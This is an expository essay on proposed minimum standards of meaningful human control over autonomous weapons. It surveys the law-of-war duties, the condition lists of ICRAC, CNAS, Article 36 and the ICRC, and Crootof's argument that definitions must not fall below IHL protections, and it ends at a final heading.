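# Proposals for a minimum standard of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

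## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces already use such weapons, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. For more than a decade, governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much of choosing and striking targets people may leave to sensors and software. Many of them endorse the slogan that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control" (MHC), by which they mean that people's control over weapons or attacks must be substantive rather than merely formal. They disagree about what makes control substantive, and several have proposed minimum standards to settle the question.

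### How an autonomous weapon works

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) are based on two tasks, selecting targets (which includes searching for, detecting and tracking them) and attacking them. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that works to protect the victims of war, called these tasks a weapon's "critical functions" in *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016). A drone that steers itself but fires only on a pilot's order is not an AWS in this sense, because steering is not a critical function.

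Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, is an autonomous weapon system when it runs in automatic mode. After the crew switches that mode on, the radar scans the ship's surroundings and a computer compares each moving object with stored criteria such as speed and heading. The gun fires when an object meets the criteria. These criteria form a target profile, the sensor pattern that triggers the weapon to apply force. The crew can stop the gun but does not select the individual missiles it fires at.

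The crew knows in advance that, while the automatic mode is on, the system will use force near the ship against something that flies like a missile, but not which missile, from what bearing or exactly when. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, treats this as the core problem with every AWS, because the environment triggers the weapon and the user does not choose the specific target, time or place.

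The gap in knowledge is narrow with Phalanx and wider with a sensor-fused munition, an example from *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo by Article 36, a British NGO that campaigns on weapons policy. A commander fires the munition over a chosen area, where its sensors search for, say, the heat signature of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. Article 36 pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match too. The user of a loitering munition knows even less, because it may circle over a wide area for a long time before it finds a target.

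Simple software does not make an autonomous weapon predictable. A program may follow fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y", and its designers may know exactly how it responds to each input, but nobody knows at activation which inputs it will receive from its surroundings. With artificial intelligence, the response is uncertain too. The ICRC (2026) warned that AI greatly increases unpredictability, particularly when the same input can produce different outputs.

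So far, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons where errors are least likely to kill civilians. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), militaries use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a person supervising. The paper also warns of a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use them.

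### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds states and people, not machines. Three of its duties apply to every attack and fall on the weapon's user, meaning anyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack. The main treaty text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction (Article 48) obliges the user to attack only lawful targets: combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object can become a military objective and later stop being one. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops. The bus can be a lawful target while it carries them, but not once it has returned to purely civilian use. A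 person watching the road might notice the change, but a weapon launched an hour earlier with the bus in its target profile would probably strike anyway. The risk is far lower with tanks and warships, because they are military by nature and not just by use.

Proportionality (Article 51) forbids an attack when the user should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A strike on a rocket launcher beside a market may be lawful at dawn, when the stalls are empty, but unlawful at noon, when shoppers are there. There is no fixed ratio for weighing civilian deaths against destroyed launchers. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the comparison calls for a human value judgement and not only a calculation, and they report that many experts think statistical tools can inform that judgement but cannot replace it.

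Precautions (Article 57) are the feasible steps a user must take to reduce civilian harm: verifying the target, choosing a weapon and method that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. The British anti-tank missile Brimstone can search for vehicles that match a stored radar signature. Article 36 (2014), citing research at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, reported that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor each engagement until the missile hit. This requirement ruled out the missile's autonomous mode, and additional mechanisms gave people oversight of the final choice of target.

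All three duties depend on facts about a particular place and moment that the user of an AWS may not know. This does not make every AWS unlawful. For example, a warship's crew can get little wrong when using a gun that fires only at fast objects approaching the ship in open sea. The legal difficulty grows as the weapon operates over a larger area or for longer, and as its targets more closely resemble civilian objects.

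### When an attack begins

The duties apply to an "attack", so the meaning of that word determines the point by which somebody must have made the judgements. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence. A crew that shoots down a missile with Phalanx is therefore attacking in the legal sense, just as a bomber crew is.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an AWS starts. On one reading, it starts whenever the weapon detects or selects a target. One objection is that an act can qualify as an attack whether or not its consequences materialise. Boulanin and colleagues prefer the moment of activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors haven't found it. They draw support from a 1982 survey by a society of military lawyers, in which the general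 feeling was that an attack takes place whenever a landmine directly endangers someone.

Whether an attack begins at launch or at the strike has practical consequences. Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition at noon and it destroys a radar at four o'clock. If the attack began at noon, the officer had to judge then what the weapon might meet anywhere in the area that afternoon, and should not have launched it if he or she could not foresee that much. If the attack began at four, the legal questions arose when no person was deciding anything, and it is hard to see who was supposed to answer them.

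Activation is the better starting point for anyone who wants a human to make the legal judgement, but the longer a weapon runs after one activation, the more strikes fit inside a single "attack". A rule that demands human control over each attack could then require only one human decision for a day of strikes. Article 36 raised a related concern in 2014, when it urged states to discuss the boundaries of an individual attack because commanders must make their legal judgements attack by attack.

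### Three states that agree on the words

People debating autonomy often classify weapons by a person's role in a "loop" of decisions. A person in the loop approves each use of force. A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it. A person out of the loop does neither once the weapon is activated.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) used these terms in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* to show how little the agreement on MHC settles. She imagined three states that all endorse the principle. State X takes it to require a person in the loop who gives informed approval for each of the weapon's actions. State Y is content with an operator on the loop who can oversee the weapon and veto its actions. State Z regards the original programming as enough control and lets people stay out of the loop (Crootof writes "off the loop").

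Three states could sign a treaty that requires meaningful human control, operate Phalanx guns on their ships in different ways, and all claim to comply. State X might require a sailor to approve every burst of fire, although a fast missile could arrive before the sailor responds. State Y might let the gun fire by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. State Z might require no sailor at the console because engineers set the gun's firing criteria years earlier.

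Crootof's positions have some basis in real debate. Supporters of a ban favour State X's reading, she notes, because requiring a person to approve every strike would rule out all AWS and allow only semi-autonomous weapons. For State Z, she cites an account of a 2014 meeting at which an American delegate implied that people would of course control autonomous weapons, because they are responsible for programming them. Governments still limit what the phrase requires in this way. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegation said in September 2026 that references to human control in a newly agreed text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. That excludes State X's reading but leaves those of States Y and Z open.

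Being in the loop is a poor measure of control. Article 36's 2013 memo describes a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop but controls almost nothing. Crootof calls such an operator a rubber stamp, and probably a legal and moral scapegoat as well. A well-trained supervisor in State Y who understands the gun and the sea around it may have more control than an approver in State X who sees only the light.

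Some campaigners define AWS as weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Crootof cites descriptions of this kind from Human Rights Watch and Article 36. Under that definition, a weapon under meaningful human control is not an AWS, so it makes no sense to ask how to keep an AWS under such control. The ICRC's broader definition avoids this problem. It also covers weapons already in service, so people can study what has made some of them acceptable.

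### Where the phrase came from

Crootof dates the first influential use of "meaningful human control" to a briefing paper that Article 36 wrote for a meeting of experts in May 2014. Article 36 presented the paper as an update of its November 2013 memo, in which it had already asked diplomats the central question, "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" Crootof credits the 2014 paper with three questions: what kind of control people should exercise, when it stops being meaningful, and how far programming can contribute to it. All three are in the 2013 memo, in nearly the same words.

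The phrase goes back at least another seven months, to Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013), in which the NGO responded to the British government. A minister had told parliament in March that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft firing based on its own sensors could be "entirely legal", provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough. Promising only "human control" would therefore exclude nothing, so the NGO wanted the word "meaningful" and a short list of what that word required.

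It also specified that people should control individual attacks. It accepted that one attack may involve several objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target and its surroundings.

In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) credits Article 36 with coining the term and cites the April 2013 paper. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini point to the same paper in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) and credit the NGO with putting MHC at the centre of the debate. April 2013 is thus the better date for the term's origin. Crootof's date still makes sense for its influence, since many states welcomed the idea at the 2014 meeting.

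That meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983 that prohibits or restricts weapons liable to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. Its member states have discussed AWS in Geneva since 2014, and its expert group works by consensus. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal AWS much as the ICRC does, as a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The talks have not yet produced a treaty. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in November that the 128 countries had agreed only to keep talking until 2028.

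### What a minimum standard has to settle

One commander writes the rules of engagement, another orders a particular attack and a third person carries it out. Crootof observes that each exercises a different kind of control, and that nobody has agreed which of them counts.

UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" from Article 36's call for meaningful human control. Without those words, the requirement could apply to the whole weapon system, its critical functions or each attack, and a government can satisfy one version while failing another.

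In 2016 the ICRC divided a weapon's life into development, the decision to deploy and activate it, and its operation. People plainly exercise control in the first two stages. The dispute is over whether that control can make up for little or no control in the third, when the weapon is selecting and attacking targets.

A commander can control an autonomous weapon by approving or vetoing its attacks, but also by limiting where and for how long it searches for targets. The advocacy group Article 36 reasoned that if the search area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander should know enough to judge what else the weapon might hit.

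At a workshop that SIPRI and the ICRC held in Stockholm in 2019, Boulanin and colleagues found two camps on how much human control is enough. One held that the more sophisticated the weapon, the less control its user needs during an attack. The other held that IHL requires people to make judgements whatever the weapon can do. The first view implies that any minimum standard will fall as the technology improves, while the second implies a fixed lower limit that still has to be defined.

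## The first lists of minimum conditions, 2014 to 2016

The first proposals for a minimum standard were lists of conditions, which four groups brought to the CCW meetings in Geneva between May 2014 and April 2016. The groups broadly agreed that the people who use weapons must have knowledge and exercise judgement, and most also wanted someone to be accountable for the result. They disagreed about how much a user must know and whether someone must be able to stop an attack after launch.

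### How the groups arrived at their lists

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of academics who work for limits on military robots, proposed the strictest list. In a statement to the May 2014 meeting, ICRAC (2014) set out three "minimum necessary conditions" for meaningful control. It reasoned that computers are better than people at fast, repetitive tasks, but that judgements about proportionate force are "not reducible to calculation".

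In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015), of the Washington think tank CNAS, looked at how soldiers, pilots and naval crews controlled existing weapons and identified three "essential components". They wanted to address three worries: that nobody would be accountable when a weapon fails, that people would shed moral responsibility for killing, and that a malfunctioning weapon might strike many wrong targets. Their list was more a description than a proposal. In its statement to the April 2015 meeting, CNAS (2015) said the components helped to explain control over weapons "that are not autonomous", and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

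Article 36 had offered a short list in 2013: adequate information, a positive action by a person to start the attack, and accountability. In April 2016 its managing partner, Richard Moyes, expanded this into four "key elements". Article 36 based the need for them on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. It follows that there must be some human control and that it must be substantial.

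These premises exclude less than they seem to. A government like Crootof's State Z can agree that force without human control is unacceptable and add that programming is a form of control. The premise about the button rules out only approval without any understanding, so a person who understood very little could still give approval. Article 36 acknowledged that it used "meaningful" to mark a threshold that states still had to define, and said that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would have left the same question open.

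In its paper for the same 2016 meeting, the ICRC asked what keeps existing autonomous weapons under control. For missile and rocket defences, it found four operational constraints: a single task, targets that are mostly objects, limits on area and time, and a procedure for switching the weapon off. It also listed five elements of control that others had suggested, without endorsing them as a standard.

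| | ICRAC | Horowitz and Scharre | Article 36 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Full awareness of the target area, including changes since planning | Enough about the target, weapon and context to act lawfully | Accurate information on the aim, technology and context | Accurate information on the weapon and context |
| **Judgement** | Active thought about the target and likely harm, with time to deliberate | An informed, conscious decision | Judgement and action while the information is current | Open question whether each attack needs its own judgement |
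| **Stopping an attack** | Always possible, and quickly | Not required | May be necessary if the weapon runs for longer | A procedure to deactivate the weapon, which reduces risk |
| **The weapon** | No condition | Design, testing and training that ensure effective control | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Predictable and reliable; limits on task, targets, area and time |
| **Accountability** | No condition | Follows from informed decisions | Covers commanders and the wider system | Covers the weapon's functioning after use |

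### What the user must know

Suppose an officer wants to send a loitering munition to search a valley for enemy radars. ICRAC's list calls for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and the ability to perceive and react to any change. The officer would need a live picture of the whole valley, good enough to show that a family has just parked beside a radar. The munition's own camera would not be enough, because it shows only the patch of ground in front of it.

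Horowitz and Scharre say the person carrying out an attack must have enough information to judge whether it is lawful. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre still regard the pilot's control as meaningful, because the pilot weighs that information against the wider situation before firing. One person does not have to know everything. A pilot who bombs a target that others have chosen may rely on their work, though not with "blind trust", and each person is responsible for their own part. By this standard, a recent intelligence report that the valley holds radars and no villages might be enough for the officer.

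Article 36 is more specific about what information the user needs. The user should know which objects fit the target profile, including unintended ones, and whether there are civilians in the area. The user should also know what the warhead does, since a large blast endangers far more bystanders than a narrow charge. Moyes also turned the NGO's earlier argument for small search areas and short running times into a rule that, in equally complex surroundings, more area or time always means less control, partly because the commander's aims may change during a long flight. The rule implies that the officer should search less of the valley or shorten the flight, but it doesn't specify by how much.

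The ICRC's constraints also reduce how much the user needs to know. A Phalanx gun, for example, fires only at objects that fly like missiles. Boulanin and colleagues later developed such constraints into a fuller set of control measures.

### What the user must decide

ICRAC wants "active cognitive participation in the attack" and enough time to think about what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm might follow. An operator who has ten seconds to approve each target on a computer's list would probably fail this test. Horowitz and Scharre also rule out an operator who presses a button by reflex, but they set no minimum time. Troops entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter, and they are still considered in control of their rifles.

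ICRAC had trouble applying its own condition. In the same statement, it accepts that guns such as Phalanx "may be acceptable" in defence, because they work in uncluttered surroundings under constant human supervision. But the crew has no time to deliberate about each missile. ICRAC calls these guns "not fully autonomous", but that does not explain how they meet conditions for meaningful control of weapons in general.

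ICRAC's chair, Noel Sharkey, restated the conditions a few years later in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He required full awareness "at the time of initiating a specific attack" and kept the demands for deliberation and a means of stopping the attack. He called this level of control "the ideal" and said that a weaker arrangement, in which a person deliberates over targets that a computer suggests, "could be acceptable". Yet he ended by listing the ideal's features as "necessary conditions". He also rejected any arrangement in which the attack goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a short time, which is hard to reconcile with the exception ICRAC had made for Phalanx.

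The groups also differed over which decisions humans must control. Article 36 still insisted on control over each attack. In 2016 it added that if autonomy broadened the meaning of "attack" to cover a whole operation, a commander might approve the operation for its broad expected results even though it included many unlawful strikes. Horowitz and Scharre left open which level of command or weapon design the requirement should apply to.

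### Whether someone must be able to stop the attack

Of the four groups, only ICRAC demands a means of rapidly suspending or aborting every attack. For the officer with the loitering munition, this would require a radio link that survives enemy jamming, a person watching the feed, and enough time to abort between the warning and the strike. The ICRC noted that such communication is particularly difficult with underwater weapons.

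Horowitz and Scharre left out the ability to intervene after launch because they thought it lacked "feasibility and precedent in warfare". In their view, people can control a missile they cannot recall, as long as they understand its behavior and limits. Article 36 says that a weapon that runs for longer may need some means of timely intervention, because the information behind the launch goes out of date. The ICRC treats intervention as one way to reduce the risk from an unpredictable weapon, alongside limiting its autonomy or not using it.

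Much of this disagreement is over how well people can predict what a weapon will do. ICRAC considered it impossible to test autonomous weapons for unanticipated circumstances. If that is right, only a person watching at the time can catch an error in those circumstances. Horowitz and Scharre rely instead on design, realistic testing and training before the attack.

The case for a means of stopping a weapon has grown stronger as software has become harder to predict. The ICRC (2026) warns that users cannot understand or predict a weapon whose functioning can change after activation through machine learning, and that this lack of control may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature. But being able to stop a weapon offers limited protection. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) observed that the supervisors of fast defensive systems may be able to prevent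 further wrong engagements but not the first.

### Control before, during and after an attack

The political scientist Heather Roff worked with Moyes on a longer account of the four elements. Their 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, divided control into three layers.

Before a war, control depends on design, procurement and training. Engineers should build weapons that fail safely and let users inspect their goals and reasoning. They should design interfaces "for the practical user and not for an ideal user in a lab" and supply guidance on where the weapon does and does not behave predictably.

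During an attack, a commander must weigh what the weapon is likely to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted harm. Roff and Moyes place this duty at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must make a legal judgement. A general who approves a campaign cannot fulfil it on behalf of the officer commanding an individual attack.

After an attack, somebody must answer for what happened, and the prospect of sanctions should make people more careful beforehand. Roff suggested that, for now, militaries treat advanced weapons like the marine mammals navies use to find mines and divers. A handler who fails to train or look after the animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty.

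This clearly answers State Z. Good programming is part of control, but it cannot replace a commander's judgement about the attack itself. Roff and Moyes are surprisingly permissive, however, about how an attack may be stopped. They say that intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. No person can act in a picosecond, so a cut-off that fast would have to be automatic. It may be an excellent safety device, but people would only design it and decide to switch it on, which would not satisfy ICRAC.

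### The catapult objection

Two months after ICRAC's statement, Scharre objected in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* that a strict reading of ICRAC's conditions would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. Horowitz and Scharre developed the point the following year. A catapult crew lacks full awareness of the target area because it cannot see what is happening behind the wall while the stone is in flight, and it cannot call the stone back. The same is true of arrows, artillery shells and unguided bombs. Some cruise missiles fly for hours before they strike, and many guided weapons have no link through which anyone could redirect them.

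The objection depends on the premise that generally accepted weapons should be able to meet any minimum condition for control. Most projectile weapons fail ICRAC's conditions, so the list describes an ideal rather than a minimum. It excludes slings as well as loitering munitions, so it also does not show what is new or troubling about autonomy.

The catapult argument succeeds as an objection to the wording of the list. One could reply that past practice should not set the standard, because expectations rise. Scharre and Horowitz report that some human rights groups think bombing a city without precision-guided weapons could be a war crime. Article 36 also noted that, under IHL, attackers are expected to be able to cancel or suspend an attack. But armies fire shells under that same law, so it can hardly require a recall signal for every projectile, and nothing in ICRAC's statement suggests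 that the group wanted to abolish artillery.

### Does it matter who chooses the target?

The best reply is that the user of an autonomous weapon, unlike a catapult crew, does not choose the specific target. Article 36 explained in 2019 that a person using a gun, shell or bomb chooses where and when force should land, while a person using a sensor-triggered weapon specifies a kind of object, and the force lands wherever and whenever the sensors detect a match within some area and period.

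A catapult crew chooses the wall it fires at, though it may not know who has walked behind it. An officer who launches a loitering munition has not chosen any particular radar. A live view and a way to abort would let the crew reconsider its target, whereas they may be the officer's only chance to choose one.

The critics accept this distinction. Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous weapon as one meant to select and strike specific targets that no person has decided to attack. They illustrate it with two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so it is useful only if the crew fires it at a radar they already know about. The Israeli Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, so its user can launch it without knowing of any particular radar. The Harpy is autonomous because it has the time and range to search, though its sensors need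 not differ much from the HARM's.

So the reply shows that autonomous weapons raise a problem that catapults do not, and it justifies special conditions for them. But it does not justify ICRAC's conditions, for two reasons. First, Article 36 acknowledges that naval mines and missile defences also strike whatever matches a profile, so the demand for deliberation would exclude Phalanx even if the conditions applied only to autonomous weapons. Second, a user can make up for not choosing the target in other ways. An officer who confines the search to one hilltop for five minutes, knowing that the only radar there is an enemy one, comes very close to choosing the target.

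There is also no sharp line between choosing a target and choosing a type of target. Scharre and Horowitz count a person as having decided if they picked out a "specific group" of targets. They classify a sensor-fused weapon as semi-autonomous because it cannot search for long and its user must already know of a particular group of tanks. But the user does not decide which tank each submunition hits. Six tanks in one field are plainly a specific group, while sixty vehicles scattered across a province look more like a type. The less the user knows about what the weapon will strike, the stronger the case for tight limits or a means of stopping it, but this sliding scale does not set a minimum.

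### How much is "sufficient"?

Horowitz and Scharre warned that calling for meaningful control without defining it merely shifts the debate to "what is meaningful?" Their own list shifts it again, to how much information is sufficient. They require an informed decision based on sufficient information, which they explain as enough for a person to make an informed decision about whether the action is lawful. Without the reference to lawfulness this would be circular, and IHL does not specify how much a commander must know either.

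If the officer's latest photograph of the valley is six hours old, ICRAC's demand for full awareness forbids the launch. The other three lists require the officer to have good information, but two competent military lawyers could apply the same list and disagree about whether this photograph is good enough. ICRAC's demand is clearer, but it also rules out weapons that almost everyone accepts and that the other lists allow.

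In a similar example from Article 36, a commander might reasonably attack a group of fighting vehicles in a small area the commander knows well. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about the surroundings of each one, and at some point the legal assessment becomes unreasonable. Moyes conceded that neither the law nor his four elements define that point.

To make the elements more practical, Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turned them into questions for the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons, such as whether a commander can limit the search area enough to evaluate each possible strike. Most of the questions still depend on the word "sufficient", and the paper acknowledges that they set no clear limits. But they do reveal trade-offs. For instance, a weapon with a broad target profile may need a smaller area and a shorter running time than one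 with a narrow profile.

People also disagree about what the information must be sufficient for. Some see meaningful human control as a way to ensure that attacks comply with existing law. Horowitz and Scharre report that others want a separate requirement, which could make a weapon illegal even if its use complied with every current rule. Under that requirement, a person might know enough to comply with current law and still not have meaningful control.

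A standard can be useful even if its wording is vague. UNIDIR pointed out in 2014 that treaties already prohibit "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining either. A list at least obliges a government to explain what its officers knew, who made the judgement and how they could have intervened. But it can do so and still set the threshold wherever it likes. Roff and Moyes expected the choice of threshold to be political, with each side favouring the one that suited its interests. Crootof, who also took up ICRAC's list in 2016, looked to the law of war for a limit on that choice.

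## Crootof: the law of war as a limit on how control is defined

Crootof argued in a 2016 article that no definition of MHC may put human control ahead of the protection that IHL already gives people in war. She did not add another list of conditions. She expected states to keep disagreeing about how much control is enough, and she thought some of that disagreement useful.

### The argument in five steps

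Crootof's reasoning runs as follows.

1. States, campaigners and sceptics all endorse MHC without agreeing on what it requires, and lists of conditions improve the debate without ending it.
2. Vagueness has advantages in a rule about new technology. Governments can agree on a principle before they agree on its details, and they can adapt their interpretation as weapons change.
3. The law on weapons already works this way. Its vague bans on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering are clear about extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest.
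4. A prohibition on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control could join those two. States would apply it when they review new weapons, and their practice would gradually give it content.
5. Such a rule is beneficial only if it does not weaken distinction, proportionality or precautions. These three duties form an "interpretative floor", and states should reject any definition of MHC that falls below it.

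### What vagueness gains and costs

Crootof models the second step on the right to life in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments that disagreed about abortion and capital punishment could all endorse that right in 1948 and argue about its meaning later.

Crootof illustrates the third step with landmines. Campaigners argued that the ban on indiscriminate weapons already covered anti-personnel mines. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, were not unlawful in themselves. Crootof presents this as good-faith disagreement about the middle ground, but it is not an encouraging precedent. The vague ban never settled the argument, and states that wanted to ban the mines had to negotiate a separate treaty in 1997 that prohibits them by name. The United States never joined. A vague rule on human control could stall in the same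 way, since few governments would buy a weapon that nobody can control at all.

MHC still has no agreed meaning. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that a weapon with no person in or on the loop can extend its user's will and so be inherently under MHC, while *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) argues that states should prohibit weapons with no person in or on the loop.

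Several governments had complained at a 2015 CCW meeting that the concept was too vague and subjective. The meeting's report also recorded a warning that using MHC as a legal test could introduce ambiguity into targeting law. Crootof's floor partly addresses that warning, because nobody could cite MHC as a reason to do less than existing law requires, however the term is defined.

### What the floor measures

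Crootof uses "floor" to mean the least protection that people must keep, whatever definition of control states adopt, rather than the least control a person must have over a weapon. A definition falls below this floor if it requires so much control that more people get hurt.

In Crootof's example of three imaginary states, the floor excludes State X's demand for approval of every action where the delay would cause deaths, but it does not exclude State Z's reliance on programming alone. State Z's commanders must still obey IHL, but they would have to do so without the floor. Anyone who wants a minimum of human control therefore needs another basis for it. They could try to derive it from the three duties, for instance by arguing that a commander who knows nothing about an area cannot judge proportionality there.

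Crootof expects meaningful human control to support the three duties in many situations, because an operator with more control is more likely to be able to take precautions. She objects to more control only when it reduces protection.

### When control could cost lives

Crootof directs most of her criticism at ICRAC's list. She repeats the catapult objection and adds that losing so many accepted weapons would harm civilians as well as soldiers.

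In her central example, a commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a bomber with a pilot on board. She considers the munition far preferable in many cases because it keeps the attacker's troops at a distance, and its accuracy lets it destroy the target without excessive force, so fewer bystanders are likely to die. A definition of MHC that favoured the bomber because it carries a person would make both sides less safe. She argues that autonomous weapons could further increase distance and accuracy, but that an overly strict definition would prevent these gains.

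The example shows that accuracy can matter more than having a person at the scene. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, because a person usually chooses the target of a guided munition. By Article 36's reasoning, the munition's user may have more control than the bomber's pilot, since the force lands where the user intends. In that case, the commander does not have to trade control for protection. Crootof needs a separate argument that a weapon that searches for its own target would be more accurate.

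Defensive systems make a better case, because their conflict between control and safety does not depend on predictions about future technology. A gun such as Phalanx may fire at a missile before any sailor knows the missile exists. If the gun had to wait for a person's "active cognitive participation", the crew might die.

Earlier in the article, Crootof uses cyber operations to show how many situations fall between full control and none. Attacks on computer networks happen too fast for people to approve every response, so she calls requiring that approval "a dangerous impediment" in both defence and offence. She asks whether cyberspace needs its own standard but does not answer. If the floor applies there too, the amount of control that states can demand must vary with the speed of the threat.

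### Whose protection counts

These examples do not all rest on the same law. Crootof concludes that states must reject any definition that brings "increased risk to soldiers and civilians", but the duties meant to set the minimum (distinction, proportionality and precautions) mainly protect civilians. None of them obliges commanders to keep their own troops safe, so nobody breaches them if a gun is too slow to save a sailor. The defensive example depends on a broader principle, which most people would accept, that rules about weapons should not get soldiers killed without good reason.

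A strict definition of control also rarely forces anyone to break IHL. A commander who may not use the munition can still obey the law by using the bomber carefully or by calling off the attack. But an attack that goes ahead without the munition may kill more people than necessary.

States have accepted that kind of outcome before. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, although tear gas might sometimes spare people whom soldiers would otherwise shoot. Governments preferred a clear rule, partly because soldiers under attack cannot easily tell one gas from another. Crootof does not discuss rules that are worth having even though they do harm in some cases, and her demand that states reject riskier definitions "outright" would exclude them.

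### What is left for human control to add

If MHC must give way whenever it conflicts with IHL, it can look redundant. Crootof's text supports two replies.

Meaningful human control (MHC) can demand more than international humanitarian law (IHL) as long as this makes nobody less safe. Two loitering munitions might be equally accurate and equally safe for the people who launch them, but only one lets its user follow its search for a target. If the expected civilian harm is the same, IHL gives no clear reason to prefer that one, but an MHC rule does.

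Second, a ban on uncontrollable weapons would apply when a state reviews a new weapon, before any commander has to judge a particular attack. The ban would add less than it seems to, because some of the weapons it would cover, such as those that keep learning after activation, may already be illegal.

Under either reply, how much MHC can require depends on how much added risk is too much, and Crootof gives no threshold. Most forms of control add some risk. A radio link may reveal a unit's position, and a soldier who watches a video feed cannot also guard the camp. If every small risk to soldiers counts against a definition, MHC can require very little. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law gives MHC a larger role, in which it supplies the processes and rules, some perhaps new, that an autonomous weapon must satisfy before anyone may use it.

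### The objection to machine killing

Crootof judges definitions of control by the harm they would cause or prevent. Many opponents of autonomous weapons object instead that a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier would. Pope Leo XIV warned in May 2026 that handing decisions about force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, takes up his warning and calls for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits the rest. If such weapons turned out to spare civilians, a definition of meaningful human control that excluded them would fail to meet Crootof's minimum standard.

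Her argument leaves some room for the objection. She welcomes philosophers and activists into the debate about what the phrase means, so ethical reasons can shape the definition as long as it makes nobody less safe. She is also writing only about how to interpret MHC, so a government that opposes machine killing on principle can still propose a ban as a new rule and defend it on its own merits. Crootof would probably not support a ban. Another of her 2016 articles, *War Torts*, calls a successful one unlikely and "possibly even detrimental", but that view does not follow from the floor.

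### Who has to show that the weapons are accurate

The floor excludes a definition of control only if that definition leads to more deaths, so it does not assume that autonomous weapons are accurate. But anyone who uses the floor to argue against limits on a particular weapon must show that the weapon would do less harm than whatever people would use instead. Crootof presents the benefits only as a possibility, writing that autonomous weapons "promise" accuracy and "may" reduce risk.

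She also does not say who bears the burden of proof. Hardly any strict standard will survive if campaigners must show that it will never cost lives. If armed forces must first demonstrate a gain, the floor will seldom protect a new weapon. The second arrangement seems fairer, because armed forces have the test data. The legal scholar Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the prediction that autonomous weapons will be more accurate than people and considers comparing the two flawed.

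Rare disasters make accuracy especially hard to prove. In a hypothetical comparison, strikes with a person in the loop kill an average of 50 civilians per 1,000 strikes. An autonomous weapon kills 20 per 1,000 in ordinary use, but on average once in 10,000 strikes it mistakes a passenger ship for a warship and kills 500 people. That error adds an average of 50 deaths per 1,000 strikes, so the autonomous weapon is worse overall, with 70 deaths per 1,000. Yet there is about a 90% chance that the error would not occur in a trial of 1,000 strikes.

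### Why control does not close the accountability gap

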